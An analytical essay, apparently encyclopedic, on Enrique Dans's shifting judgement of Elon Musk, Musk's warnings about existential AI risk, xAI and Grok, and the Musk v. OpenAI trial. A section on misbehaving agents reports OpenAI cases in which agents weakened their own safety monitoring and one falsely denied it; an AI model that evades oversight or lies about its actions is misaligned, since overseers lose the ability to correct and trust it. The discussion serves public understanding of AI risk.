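# Enrique Dans on Elon Musk, xAI and Grok

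## Enrique Dans and his changing judgement of Elon Musk

Enrique Dans is a Spanish professor of innovation who has written about technology for more than twenty years. He often writes about Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX and owns the social network X, formerly Twitter. Dans has disputed Musk's views on artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2017, but he also admired Musk as an entrepreneur and soured on him only in 2024 and 2025.

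### Career and outlets

Dans joined IE Business School in Madrid in September 1990 as an assistant professor of information systems, according to his curriculum vitae, *Enrique Dans*, and has stayed there since, apart from doctoral studies at the University of California, Los Angeles. His first degree was in biology. IE Business School's *Faculty Spotlight* lists his research interests as the new economy and the effects of technology on consumers and business. It gives his following on Twitter, which Musk later bought, as more than 266,000. Dans is also director of innovation at TuringDream, a startup that applies AI to education.

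Dans writes mainly on his personal blog, in Spanish. Its *llms.txt*, a file that describes the site to language models, dates his daily posts from 2003 and the English versions of many of them, on Medium, from July 2013. The file also warns that his positions may change over the years, and that readers should not take an old article as his present view unless a recent one confirms it. He also writes a column for Invertia, the business section of the Spanish online newspaper El Español, and articles for the American business magazine Fast Company. On AI in general, his April 2026 Invertia column *Cae mal la inteligencia artificial* dismisses uncritical optimism as propaganda and reflexive pessimism as unproductive nostalgia, and calls for society to regulate and audit AI and hold it to explicit social goals.

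### Musk's ventures in AI

Musk co-founded OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT, as a non-profit in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In March 2023 he and the other signatories of an open letter asked laboratories to stop training the most powerful models for six months. That year he also founded a competitor, xAI, which released its chatbot Grok in November and built it into X. From 2024 he fought OpenAI in court. xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes, on 27 October 2025. SpaceX has owned xAI since February 2026.

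Dans formed his opinion of Musk as an entrepreneur mostly from ventures other than xAI: electric cars, rockets and, after Musk bought Twitter in 2022, a social network.

### Admiration with reservations, 2017 to July 2024

When Dans first disagreed with Musk's warnings about AI, in July 2017, he began by describing him as a widely admired man with proven achievements. Six years later Musk was still admired, despite considerable evidence that he should not be. Dans's *Llámalo X* (2023), which El Español published on 26 July, just after Musk had dropped the Twitter name, describes a scorched-earth policy in which Musk had cut the staff below what the company needed to run decently and had tried without success to repair its accounts. Dans also lists unpaid office rent, dismissals without compensation and broken contracts. He finds problems even with the new brand, which someone else had already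 registered in Japan. In San Francisco, the company had not requested the permits it needed to take down the old sign.

Dans concludes that Musk had done practically everything at Twitter badly, but he declines to predict failure. Musk wanted an "everything app", a single program for messages, news, payments and identification, like China's WeChat. Dans concedes that this was hard, but so was starting a rocket company from nothing and making it the leader of its industry, or building a carmaker worth more than all the others combined. He wonders whether the chaos might be free publicity. He ends curious about what Musk has in mind, and confident that Musk seldom does anything without a purpose.

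A year later, Dans's curiosity had turned into something close to an endorsement. His *Elon Musk y el factor X* (2024) appeared on 24 July, three days after Joe Biden announced in an 88-word post on X that he would not seek a second term as president. Dans thought Biden's choice of X settled the argument about Musk's purchase of the network. He argues that no rival, including Bluesky and Mastodon, had displaced it, and that users who left came to accept that the alternatives were not as good. He grants that X may still have trouble with bots, trolls and hate speech, but thinks it is better placed than any rival to solve those problems.

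Dans also sees a general pattern in how Musk's businesses develop. They lose money for a time while Musk learns what he calls the first principles of the trade and studies the smallest details. In many cases they then advance quickly, once the people around him realise that he has built something different and usually better. Dans cites SpaceX and Tesla as examples, and expects X to follow them and become, within some years, much better than Twitter ever was. He reserves judgement only on the price of 44 billion dollars.

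Musk had endorsed Donald Trump for president eleven days before this column came out, but Dans does not mention it. The endorsement did not immediately turn him against Musk.

### The column of October 2024

Politics entered Dans's writing on Musk in the autumn of 2024. *Musk, el futuro... y la política* (2024), published in El Español on 16 October, tries to explain why Tesla's shares fell by almost 10% after the company's "We, Robot" event on 10 October. The shares had still not recovered when the article appeared. At the event, Tesla showed driverless taxis without steering wheel or pedals, a driverless bus for twenty people, and humanoid robots that walked among the guests, served drinks and chatted.

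Dans first addresses the suspicion that the show was faked, with operators steering the vehicles remotely and actors voicing the robots. He accepts that this may be true but thinks it unimportant, because every company does such things and the concept cars at motor shows are little better than papier-mâché. He also concedes that Musk gave no exact date for any of the products and joked about his own habit of being too optimistic. But Dans argues that Musk's products usually do arrive, though late, and that Musk has kept harder promises than these, such as recovering and reusing parts of rockets.

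Tesla's sales were going reasonably well, its cars had more and more range, and SpaceX had just caught a returning rocket in mid-air. Dans therefore reasons that something other than the products or the companies must have turned the markets against "one of the great geniuses of our time".

Musk had been vehemently airing his political ideas, amid what looked to Dans like an enormous personality crisis, and this had made him disliked by half of a deeply polarised United States and by countless people elsewhere. Dans considers Musk's support for Trump's candidacy worse than his outspokenness. He writes that Trump hates everything Musk used to represent, especially electric vehicles and renewable energy, and that Musk betrayed all his principles by supporting him. Dans calls this naked hypocrisy and mentions the stickers American Tesla owners were using to tell other drivers that they had bought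 the car before Musk became an idiot.

Dans uses education to link dislike among drivers to the share price. He says the average Democratic voter, unlike the average Republican voter, has a university degree. Because stock analysts have to study a great deal, he reasons that the people who make and influence markets belong to the group Musk has offended, and that after Musk's support for Trump they may no longer believe what he tells them about the future. Dans asks whether the market is pricing in the fact that nobody believes Musk any more, and he offers no other explanation. He then asks whether Musk has become a burden to his own companies, which would be serious because Dans has little doubt that they are what they are thanks to Musk. He closes the column with his grandmother's advice to stay out of politics.

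### Did politics bring down Tesla's shares?

Dans's argument is weakest where he rules out the event itself. A share price depends on how much investors expect a company to earn and when. Investors can learn little about the timing from a presentation with no firm dates, and a robot that needs an actor behind it suggests that the money is further off than the stage show implied. Dans reports both facts in his own column. His comparison with concept cars does not make them irrelevant, because a carmaker that exhibits a cardboard prototype still makes its money from ordinary cars. Tesla's investors also wanted to know whether its vehicles could drive themselves, which a remote-controlled demonstration would not have shown.

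The timing also counts against Dans's explanation. Musk's support for Trump had been public for three months by the time of the event. If it had made investors trust Musk less, the share price should have reflected that from July onwards, and Dans names nothing political at the event that would explain a fall just after it. He could reply that lost trust affects the price only when Musk asks investors to believe something. The column suggests something like this when it says that Musk used to talk about the future and make people want it, whereas now he shows it to them and many of them sell. That would explain the timing, but not why investors had stopped believing him. Dans concedes that Musk had been missing his own deadlines for years, and an investor of any party could hold that against him.

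The argument from education is the weakest part of the case. An average over millions of voters is poor evidence about the few thousand people who trade or rate Tesla's shares, and an analyst who detests Musk still loses money by misjudging his company. At least one well-known analyst thought the alliance with Trump was good for business. Sherwood News' *One of Tesla’s biggest bulls is changing his tune with Elon Musk* quotes him in 2025 calling Trump's presence in the White House the best thing that had ever happened to Musk and Tesla, because it would bring deregulation and a federal plan for self-driving vehicles. The shares also soon rebounded, rising about 22% on 24 October 2024, the day after Tesla published its quarterly results, while Musk was still campaigning for Trump.

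Later events better supported the broader suspicion that politics would seriously harm Musk's companies. Pringle reported in the Fortune article *Elon Musk admits he’s juggling DOGE and his other businesses* (2025) that by 11 March 2025 Tesla's shares had fallen 54% since December. Musk was by then working on DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, and admitted that he was running his companies "with great difficulty". The analyst whom Sherwood News quoted changed his mind within a week, complaining that Musk was putting all his energy into DOGE and had hardly been seen at any Tesla factory for two months.

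This is a political cause, but it works differently from the one Dans proposed. The analyst was worried about an absent chief executive and did not object to Musk's choice of candidate or question his honesty. The fall also began after the election, so it cannot support an explanation of what happened in October. Dans was right to see a business risk in Musk's politics, but the price movement that prompted him to write was weak evidence of it.

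In his October 2024 column, Dans still regards Musk as a genius who has made a terrible mistake, and he dwells longest on the harm to Musk and his companies. He also calls it deeply disturbing that such a man backs a candidate who might bring on the worst crisis in American history, but he does not yet object to how much power Musk holds.

### The break of March 2025

Dans gave no new judgement of Musk for some months. His *El patetismo de los argumentos desactualizados* (2024), published on 11 December, praises Tesla at length for making the electric car desirable and for showing the older manufacturers that their technology was obsolete, without mentioning Musk. The omission is noticeable because Dans had credited Musk with the success of all his companies two months earlier, but it may mean nothing, since the column is about electric cars and their critics.

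Dans's *Un mundo sin césares* (12 March 2025) leaves no such doubt. Its main target is Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who had worn a T-shirt with a Latin slogan likening himself to Caesar. Jay Graber, the head of the rival network Bluesky, had responded with a T-shirt of the same design that said "a world without Caesars" in Latin. The second Caesar is Musk, who Dans now writes bought Twitter because he had grown tired of playing with companies and wanted to play with countries, or with the whole world. Dans adds that the purchase never had anything to do with making money or with free speech.

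Set beside the column of July 2024, this is a reversal on nearly every point:

| Question | July 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Why did Musk buy Twitter? | Probably for its unique place in public conversation | To open his way into politics |
| What is becoming of X? | It will be much better than Twitter was | It has become a cesspit of insults, racism and hate speech |
| Why do users stay? | The alternatives are not as good | Their contacts are there, and starting again elsewhere is too much work |
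| What is Bluesky? | One of many failed replacements | A network built to withstand a billionaire's takeover |

In both years, Dans sees that few users leave. He first took this as a sign of quality, and later as a sign that they are trapped and that Musk had counted on it.

In his new account of the Twitter purchase, Dans says that "we now know" what Musk was after, but he bases this only on what Musk did later. In a 2023 column, Dans himself recalled that Musk had tried to get out of the deal once he understood what he was buying, and had completed it only because he had to. Musk is unlikely to have tried to back out if he had a settled plan to win political power through Twitter, unless he was merely haggling over the price. It seems more likely that he found a political use for the network after he owned it.

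In the March column Dans tells a different story about Musk, but his change of principle is more fundamental. In 2024 he had described with approval how Musk's companies lose money for years while Musk puts the pieces in place, until the results prove him right. Now he criticises the same indulgence. He argues that an all-powerful chief executive meets almost no opposition as long as the results are good or he has an exciting enough project to sell, and that Trump, Javier Milei and Vladimir Putin offer voters the same bargain: give me all the power, remove the checks, and you will see how well it goes. Dans writes that nobody should run a country like a company, and notes that he himself teaches people to run companies.

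So Dans changed his mind about Musk between 16 October 2024 and 12 March 2025, a period in which Trump won the election and Musk went to work for his administration. Dans does not name a single event that changed his mind, but the remark about playing with countries makes it fairly safe to infer that Musk's entry into government did.

By November 2025, Dans had extended his complaint to AI. In *Grokipedia* (2025), an article for Fast Company, he calls Musk a "Bond villain" who uses an AI-written encyclopedia to impose his view of the world. Dans still grants that Musk "has built many remarkable things". But he used to cite the rockets and satellites as proof that Musk delivers what he promises. He now lists them, along with the social network and the AI models, as layers of global infrastructure under one man's control.

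## Is AI a threat to humanity? Musk's warnings and Dans's answer

Dans and Musk's first disagreement about AI was over existential risk, the risk that AI will destroy humanity or permanently end people's control over their future. Musk had been warning of it since 2014, and Dans thought the fear was irrational.

### Musk's case

Musk argued that AI could be dangerous before he used the image he is remembered for. Geier (2014), in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, quotes him in early October 2014 worrying about a machine capable of "recursive self-improvement" whose "utility function" is harmful to humanity. A utility function is the measure of success that a system tries to maximize. Recursive self-improvement means that the system gets better both at its task and at improving itself, so its abilities may grow faster than anyone can follow. Together, the two ideas describe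 a machine with a badly chosen goal that has become too capable for people to correct. Such a machine could be dangerous without hating anyone. If the spam filter in the headline were powerful enough and valued only the absence of spam, one way for it to succeed would be to get rid of people.

Later that month, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Musk warned that AI could be mankind's "biggest existential threat", as Entis reported in *Elon Musk* (2014). He compared AI developers to the man in old stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon he summons. "Doesn't work out", Musk added, according to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares AI research to satanic ritual*. The demon comparison made the headlines, but in the sentence before it Musk had proposed regulatory oversight, perhaps both national and international.

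He expanded on that proposal at a meeting of US state governors in July 2017. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*, reports that Musk asked them to regulate AI before anything went wrong. TechRadar's *Elon Musk warns 'AI is a fundamental risk'* quotes him saying that normally bad things happen, the public protests, and a regulatory agency appears many years later. He contrasted AI with car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food, none of which had threatened civilisation as a whole. A society survives a plane crash and can learn from it, but Musk thought that with AI the lesson might come too late.

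He also told the governors that companies would not slow down on their own, because a company that stopped to check whether its system was safe would hear from its shareholders that a competitor was moving faster. Only a regulator, he said, could tell "all the teams in the game" to pause together. This is a standard collective action problem, and Musk stated it well, six years before he founded xAI.

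In Musk's example of a catastrophe, an AI trying to raise the value of defence investments might start a war without any robots, using hacking and disinformation, with faked news, email accounts and press releases. This is a plausible account of how software could do enormous harm, but that harm falls well short of extinction, and Musk did not explain how it would lead to extinction.

### Dans's reply

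Dans answered such warnings the same month in El Español, in a column called *Inteligencia artificial y miedos irracionales* ("Artificial intelligence and irrational fears"). He asks whether the dangers exist at all, and his title makes clear that he thinks they don't. He also asks whether Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates are experts on AI, implying that success with cars, black holes or software does not qualify someone to forecast its future.

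Dans accepted that AI was advancing. In an interview that El País published on 2 July 2017, two weeks before Musk addressed the governors, he complained that "siren songs" were guiding people in AI, but he also described its victories over human players and called AlphaGo's defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol a huge milestone. He had written about that match at the time. In a passage that the blog Filosofitis (2016) quotes, he said the real challenge was to build machines that work with people instead of beating them. The questions that mattered to him were what kind of society would result, how it would distribute wealth and what role humans would have in it. "Technological development cannot be stopped", he added. Dans probably found Musk's fear irrational partly because he thought societies would decide the outcome, whereas Musk was describing a machine that would take that decision away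 from them.

His idea of what AI is may also have played a part, although he stated it most clearly six years later, in *El futuro ecosistema de la IA* (17 May 2023), where he objects to the name. AI is not intelligent, he writes, because it only makes more or less sophisticated statistical correlations, and it is not artificial, because it works with data that people have generated. If that is what AI is, the idea of a machine plotting against humanity sounds absurd.

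But Musk's 2014 argument requires only a goal that people specified badly and a system able enough to pursue it. A purely statistical system, with no intentions or consciousness, could meet both conditions. What the system can do matters much more than what it is made of, and Dans himself expected it to do a great deal. In *La IA, los accels y los decels* (November 2023), he predicted that in less than five years every company that was not an AI company would no longer exist. A technology that can do that is hard to dismiss as mere correlation. By the following autumn, he seems to have lost patience with people who belittled it. In *Inteligencia artificial y actitudes* (2024), Dans calls curiosity and admiration the logical response to ChatGPT, and contrasts them with the habit of provoking errors to ridicule it on social networks.

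### Who counts as an expert?

Asking about Musk's expertise was reasonable in 2017 because he was relying on his own authority. He told the governors, who had no way to check what he had seen, that he had "access to the very most cutting edge AI" and that people should be really concerned about it.

Dans was not alone in disagreeing with Musk. In August 2017 Musk wrote on Twitter that AI carried "vastly more risk" than North Korea. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Sorry Elon Musk, machines will not win* cites the opposing view of Ryan Calo, a specialist in robotics law at the University of Washington, who found nothing in the research to suggest that AI could fully model even the intelligence of a lower mammal. Calo was describing the research of 2017, so his point is now dated. His test was also an odd one, because a system can be dangerous without having all the intelligence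 of a mammal.

Six years later, the experts' views had shifted. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, headed the signatories of the pause letter of March 2023. El Mundo's *Cómo regular el auge de la IA* (2023) quotes his fear that success in building superhuman intelligence could be the ruin of the human race. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, also signed, explaining that he probably would not have done so a year earlier but that an unexpected acceleration in the technology had changed his mind. That May, leading executives and researchers signed a statement about the "risk of extinction" from AI, which UNAM's *Los líderes del sector advierten sobre el 'riesgo de extinción'* covers.

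Bengio's explanation partly excuses Dans, since a columnist can hardly be blamed for seeing no need for such a letter in 2017 if one of the field's most distinguished researchers saw none in early 2022. But the objection based on credentials stopped working in 2023, because readers who defer to experts can no longer cite them to dismiss the danger. It was always an awkward objection for Dans to make, as he is a professor of innovation and not a machine-learning researcher.

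Not all experts agree with Musk, either. Fortune's *xAI's 'rebellious' Grok chatbot may amuse Elon Musk and his fans* quotes Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, who said in late 2023 that she respected the existential concern but found the risks "that are here and now" more urgent. Her position is close to the one Dans has taken in recent years, and one can hold it without calling anyone irrational.

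### What misbehaving agents can prove

Dans's other question, whether the dangers exist, has also become harder to answer with a plain no. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. A few days later, according to ABC News, the company described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

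An agent that weakens its monitoring during an ordinary job is a small example of what Musk described in 2014, a system that pursues a goal by means its makers did not want. The cases are good evidence for that half of his argument but no evidence for the other half, in which the system improves itself until nobody can correct it. People noticed what these agents had done, and OpenAI was able to investigate and publish it, although a list of published cases can contain only the ones that somebody noticed. We also can't tell much from 19 cases about how common the problem is, since OpenAI's agents may have completed an enormous number of tasks without incident over the same months.

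People who expect AI to keep causing manageable accidents and people who expect a catastrophe would both have predicted such cases, so the cases don't show which group is right. They do show that AI systems sometimes do things their makers didn't intend, and that danger doesn't come only from the people who use them.

### Regulation before or after the damage

Both men want governments to regulate AI. Musk fears that regulators will act too late, while Dans, in his May 2023 column, fears that they will act too early and without understanding the subject.

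He calls regulation the key to whether AI will be in many hands or in few. But he complains that the people who regulate usually lack the slightest idea of what they are regulating, and that they follow criteria as absurd as "social alarm". His example is the draft of the European Union's AI law. As Dans read it, anyone who put an algorithm on the market would have to license it and certify that it posed no possible risk. A large corporation can afford such a procedure. A scattered community of programmers who publish their code for free generally cannot, so the clause would practically put an end to open-source generative AI. Dans regards open source as one of the best guarantees against the manipulation of algorithms, and he feared that the EU would hand the future to a few corporations by accident. (The law that the EU adopted in 2024 imposes lighter duties on many open models, which meets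 part of his objection.)

Dans does not mention Musk in that column, but he identifies the main drawback of Musk's proposal. If officials write the rules before anyone knows what the harm will look like, they are tempted to cover every conceivable harm, and the largest companies are best able to comply. Musk could answer that an unfair market is better than extinction, which is a good answer if extinction is a serious possibility. If the worst that AI can do is put people out of work or distort what they read, governments can wait, make mistakes and correct them. Dans's case for caution in regulating AI therefore depends on his 2017 judgement that the fear of extinction is irrational, and he did not argue for that judgement again in 2023.

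By April 2026 Dans sounded much more eager to regulate, calling in an Invertia column for society to audit AI and give it explicit social goals. It was mostly his target that had changed. He had already called regulation the key in 2023, but then he was angry at incompetent officials, and in 2026 he was angry at the companies. OpenAI had just proposed a public wealth fund and trials of a four-day week. Dans finds the ideas reasonable and even interesting, but he objects that they come from firms whose power grows much faster than any effective democratic control.

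Dans did change his mind on one point. In 2023 he considered social alarm an absurd basis for policy. In 2026, nine years after his column on irrational fears, he writes that the public's distrust of AI "is not imaginary" and that workers who worry about their jobs are not reacting irrationally. But he has not adopted Musk's position. The fears he defends concern jobs, inequality, monopolies and the electricity that data centres consume, not extinction. He also still opposes halting the technology, and writes that the answer should be to keep others from expropriating the future, not to stop it.

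### The pause letter

Musk's idea of a pause for all the teams at once came back in *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable six-month pause covering systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, lists their other requests, including new regulatory authorities, watermarks to identify AI-generated material, liability rules and money for safety research.

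Dans wrote columns about the control of AI in May 2023 and about the speed of its development in November, but neither mentions the letter. The November column, which comes closer to the subject, describes a bitter fight between "accels", who want to develop AI as fast as possible, and "decels", who want to pause it and study its effects on jobs and the world. Dans sides with neither. He writes that the decels want "what they consider" responsible growth, and that the accels behave as though seized by an incredible hurry. He is warmer towards the OpenAI scientists who fit neither label because, according to one account of that month's boardroom crisis, they wanted to do things better but not necessarily more slowly.

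Dans would probably not have signed the letter, judging by this, his 2016 remark that technology cannot be stopped, and his refusal in 2026 to stop the future. Other Spanish commentators openly rejected it, on grounds he might well have shared. ELLIS Alicante's *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which the AI researcher Nuria Oliver wrote for El País, warns against "sensationalistic apocalypticism" and asks governments to regulate intelligently and to curb abuses by companies that have accumulated unprecedented power.

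### Did Musk contradict himself?

Musk signed the letter in March. By mid-April he was promising a rival to ChatGPT, as Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023) reported. In July he announced xAI.

Critics doubted Musk's motives even before xAI existed. *Moratoire artificiel* (2023), an essay in the French magazine Esprit, finds it striking that Musk signed the call for a moratorium after dismantling the ethics committees in his own businesses. It also suggests that a moratorium could benefit the institutions whose work was supposed to be the problem. The same suspicion could also apply to xAI, since a pause would have held back the leaders while a latecomer caught up.

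Taken literally, the letter did not forbid what Musk did. Pixel Envy's *Grok This* points out, with some irony, that seven months had passed by the time Grok appeared, and that the letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, which Grok was not, by xAI's own account. Musk's own words also count against the theory that he wanted the pause in order to catch up. In June he said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to it (Mollman, 2023). If he expected his rivals to ignore the pause, he could not have been counting on it for an advantage, but he made the remark afterwards, when it was convenient.

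There is also some evidence that Musk's concern was genuine. He had been voicing it for nine years, even when it earned him mostly ridicule. The LessWrong post *Elon Musk plans AI start-up to rival OpenAI* reproduces a press report in which two people then involved in OpenAI said that attitudes to safety were among the reasons he clashed with its management. Pastis noted in *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* (2023) that when Musk launched xAI, he took on Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser.

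Musk's conduct doesn't affect whether his warning is true, since a doctor who smokes may still be right about tobacco. But his conduct does matter, because he presents xAI as an answer to the danger.

### The curious machine

Musk's answer is that xAI will build an AI whose goal is to understand the universe. Such an AI "will be less likely to annihilate humans", he said in the April 2023 interview reported in La Voz's *Elon Musk trabaja en una inteligencia artificial*. He reasons that humanity is an interesting part of the universe, so a "maximally curious" system would learn more from a world with people in it and would be inclined to help them survive.

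Curiosity is also a utility function, so Musk's own argument of 2014 applies to it. A system that values only knowledge has no reason to value people beyond what it can learn from them, just as biologists can find mice fascinating and still keep them in cages. A curious machine might preserve a few humans for study, lose interest once it had understood them, or want the planet's resources for a larger telescope. To be safe, it would have to care about human welfare as well as human behaviour, and that concern, rather than its curiosity, would make it safe. xAI would also need a reliable way of giving a system that motive. Its first product did little to reassure anyone. Fortune called it "awfully strange" that a company should first demonstrate its work on safety with a sarcastic chatbot that had "a rebellious streak".

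Musk has since put more weight on speed. In a later post, quoted in PC Gamer's *Musk saying game on to AI and creating a baby Grok*, he wrote "I resisted AI for too long. Living in denial" and added "Now it is game on." He went further in August 2026, in a talk to the staff of Cursor, a maker of AI programming tools that SpaceX had bought for 60 billion dollars. Landymore (2026), citing a report by The Information in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, writes that Musk said AI models would inevitably become too advanced for humans to control, and that SpaceX's AI division therefore had to build them before other companies did.

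Landymore thinks Musk's remark makes no sense, because if nobody will be able to control the machine, it cannot matter who builds it. But it matters a great deal if the builder of the first uncontrollable AI can shape its values beforehand, just as parents influence what kind of adults their children become without controlling them once they are grown. Musk's remark would then fit with his hopes for a curious machine. Landymore does not report that Musk argued this way, so this reading may be too generous to him.

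Even with the repair, Musk needs a reason to believe that his company would shape those values better than its rivals. Landymore finds none in the reported remarks, and regards Grok's record of racist output as a reason to believe the opposite. Another flaw in the argument is that any laboratory can use it, and each one that decides it had better get there first gives the others a reason to hurry. Musk described that race to the governors in 2017, when he wanted a regulator to stop it.

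## Who should control AI: OpenAI, the lawsuit and Musk's companies

Six years before he founded xAI, Musk fell out with OpenAI's other founders over who should control an advanced AI. He later sued, saying that he had funded a charity and its managers had turned it into a business. OpenAI replies that he also wanted it to become a business, provided he controlled it. Dans criticises OpenAI on other grounds, and in June 2026 he made much the same criticism of Musk.

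### Charity or business?

Musk told the court in 2026 that he had meant OpenAI to be a counterweight to Google. According to Slashdot's *Musk Testifies OpenAI Was Created As Nonprofit To Counter Google*, he traced the idea to an argument about AI safety with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him "a speciesist for being pro-human". He wanted an open-source, non-profit alternative. "I could have started it as a for profit and I chose not to", he testified. The founders' manifesto supports his account. Fortune (2015) reported at the time that they planned to fund non-commercial research.

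Musk's private emails support him less. OpenAI (2024), a party to the case with an obvious interest in which emails people read, published a selection of them that December. In November 2015, Musk told Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that the proposed structure "doesn't seem optimal" and that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better. Altman's plan also limited openness from the start by requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

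By 2017 the founders were worried about money. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human abilities, would take less than $10 billion of hardware. That was still far more than donors were giving. In a March post, OpenAI (2024) said the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In July 2017 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, reported that Musk had said a non-profit was right early on but might not be any longer.

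They then negotiated over a for-profit company but disagreed about its terms. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to hold between 50 and 60% of the shares. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", but added that this would change quickly, and he expected to end up with a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen. OpenAI's summary, that he demanded "absolute control", leaves out that he expected his control to be temporary. Sutskever and Brockman did not believe he would give it up. On 20 September they reminded him that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, and argued that the new company should not give Musk the chance to become a dictator.

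Musk broke off the talks nine minutes later. He told them to do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding them until they committed themselves, because otherwise he was a fool paying for someone else's startup. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

Both sides can use this exchange. Musk had just spent weeks planning to run OpenAI as a company, so he can hardly have thought its charitable form essential. But once the plan failed, he made further money conditional on that form, and Altman reassured him. Musk left the board in February 2018. When OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March 2019, with a cap on investors' profits and the non-profit in charge, it sent him the announcement in advance. According to OpenAI, his only comment was that the announcement should say he had no financial interest in the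 new arm.

### The case in court

Musk sued OpenAI in a Californian state court at the end of February 2024. In his complaint, quoted by Fortune (2024), he called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, its largest backer. The suit relied on a contract that was not a formal written agreement signed by all parties, according to experts cited by Benzinga. Musk withdrew the suit in June, the day before a judge was due to consider dismissing it. He kept the right to sue again, and did so in federal court on 5 August.

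In February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered 97.4 billion dollars for the non-profit that controls OpenAI. In a statement reported by El Cronista, Musk said he wanted to return OpenAI to open source and safety. Altman declined and offered to buy Twitter for a tenth of the sum. But the bid could hurt OpenAI even if nobody accepted it, as Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* points out. OpenAI wanted its non-profit to give up control of the business and had to compensate it fairly, and Musk's public offer made a low price harder to defend. OpenAI countersued in April and called the bid part of a harassment campaign.

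In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the main claim go to trial, although she found the evidence unclear, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. MIT Technology Review reported that some lawyers were baffled that a former donor or director could sue at all. Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial. He still accused OpenAI's leaders of breach of charitable trust, for betraying the purpose of his donations, and of unjust enrichment, for profiting unfairly from that betrayal. He asked for up to $134 billion and the removal of Altman and Brockman.

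The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April and lasted three weeks. The defendants argued that Musk was suing to help xAI and had done what he accused them of. When questioned, Musk conceded that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train its own, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. He said that AI companies generally use this technique, called distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's answers.

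On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their finding was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

### What the verdict left undecided

The time limits were three years for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment, counted from when Musk knew, or with reasonable diligence should have known, that he could sue. Counting back from 5 August 2024 gives cut-off dates of 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022, as The American Bazaar reports. The jury's finding is plausible if Musk had read the announcement of the for-profit arm in 2019. He could reply that a capped business under a charity's control was acceptable and that the real betrayal came later, but he would have to show he had no earlier reason to suspect it.

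The verdict form covered only the timing of Musk's claims, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The jurors did not have to decide whether OpenAI had bound itself to remain a non-profit, or whether it had exceeded its purpose by becoming a commercial company, because a late claim fails whether or not it is true. OpenAI therefore overstated the verdict when it said the jury had found the suit to be "an after-the-fact contrivance", and so did Musk when he wrote that the only open question was when his former partners had stolen the charity.

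Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. (xAI's appeal there, begun in July 2026, belongs to a separate suit accusing OpenAI of taking trade secrets.) He also has antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, which bear more closely on who controls AI. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reports that in July he won an order that could lead the court to consider them. The judge was sceptical, and *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reports that one lesson she had drawn from the trial was that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry".

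### Dans's fear of a few owners

No known article by Dans covers OpenAI's founding, Musk's lawsuit or the trial, so there is no basis for placing him on either side. Two months after the verdict, he discussed a different suit, in which Apple accuses OpenAI of obtaining Apple's hardware secrets through former employees. His *Apple contra OpenAI* (2026) treats the accusation as unproven and focuses less on who wins in court than on who will control the device through which people talk to AI.

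Dans had already discussed who should control AI in *Algoritmos propios o ajenos* (June 2023). He fears that a few companies will capture the technology, or that regulators will accept only algorithms from firms that supposedly guarantee their safety. He makes fun of the idea that algorithms will rise up and attack us. He complains that large companies, probably including OpenAI, present AI as so difficult and dangerous that only they can handle it. If everyone believes them and uses their systems, he argues, they will collect everyone's data and become the most powerful companies in the world. He would rather each company trained its own algorithms on its own data.

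Dans identifies a real conflict of interest, because a warning about danger can protect the company that issues it from competitors. But the warning may still be true, and the column does not examine whether it is. His alternative also assumed that the barriers to developing algorithms had fallen. In November 2025, he wrote in *Con OpenAI repetimos la historia de las Big Tech* that spending on data centres, chips and talent was raising those barriers brutally. Both can be right, since adapting an existing model is much cheaper than training a leading one. But companies that build "their own" AI by adapting a model may still depend on whoever trained it.

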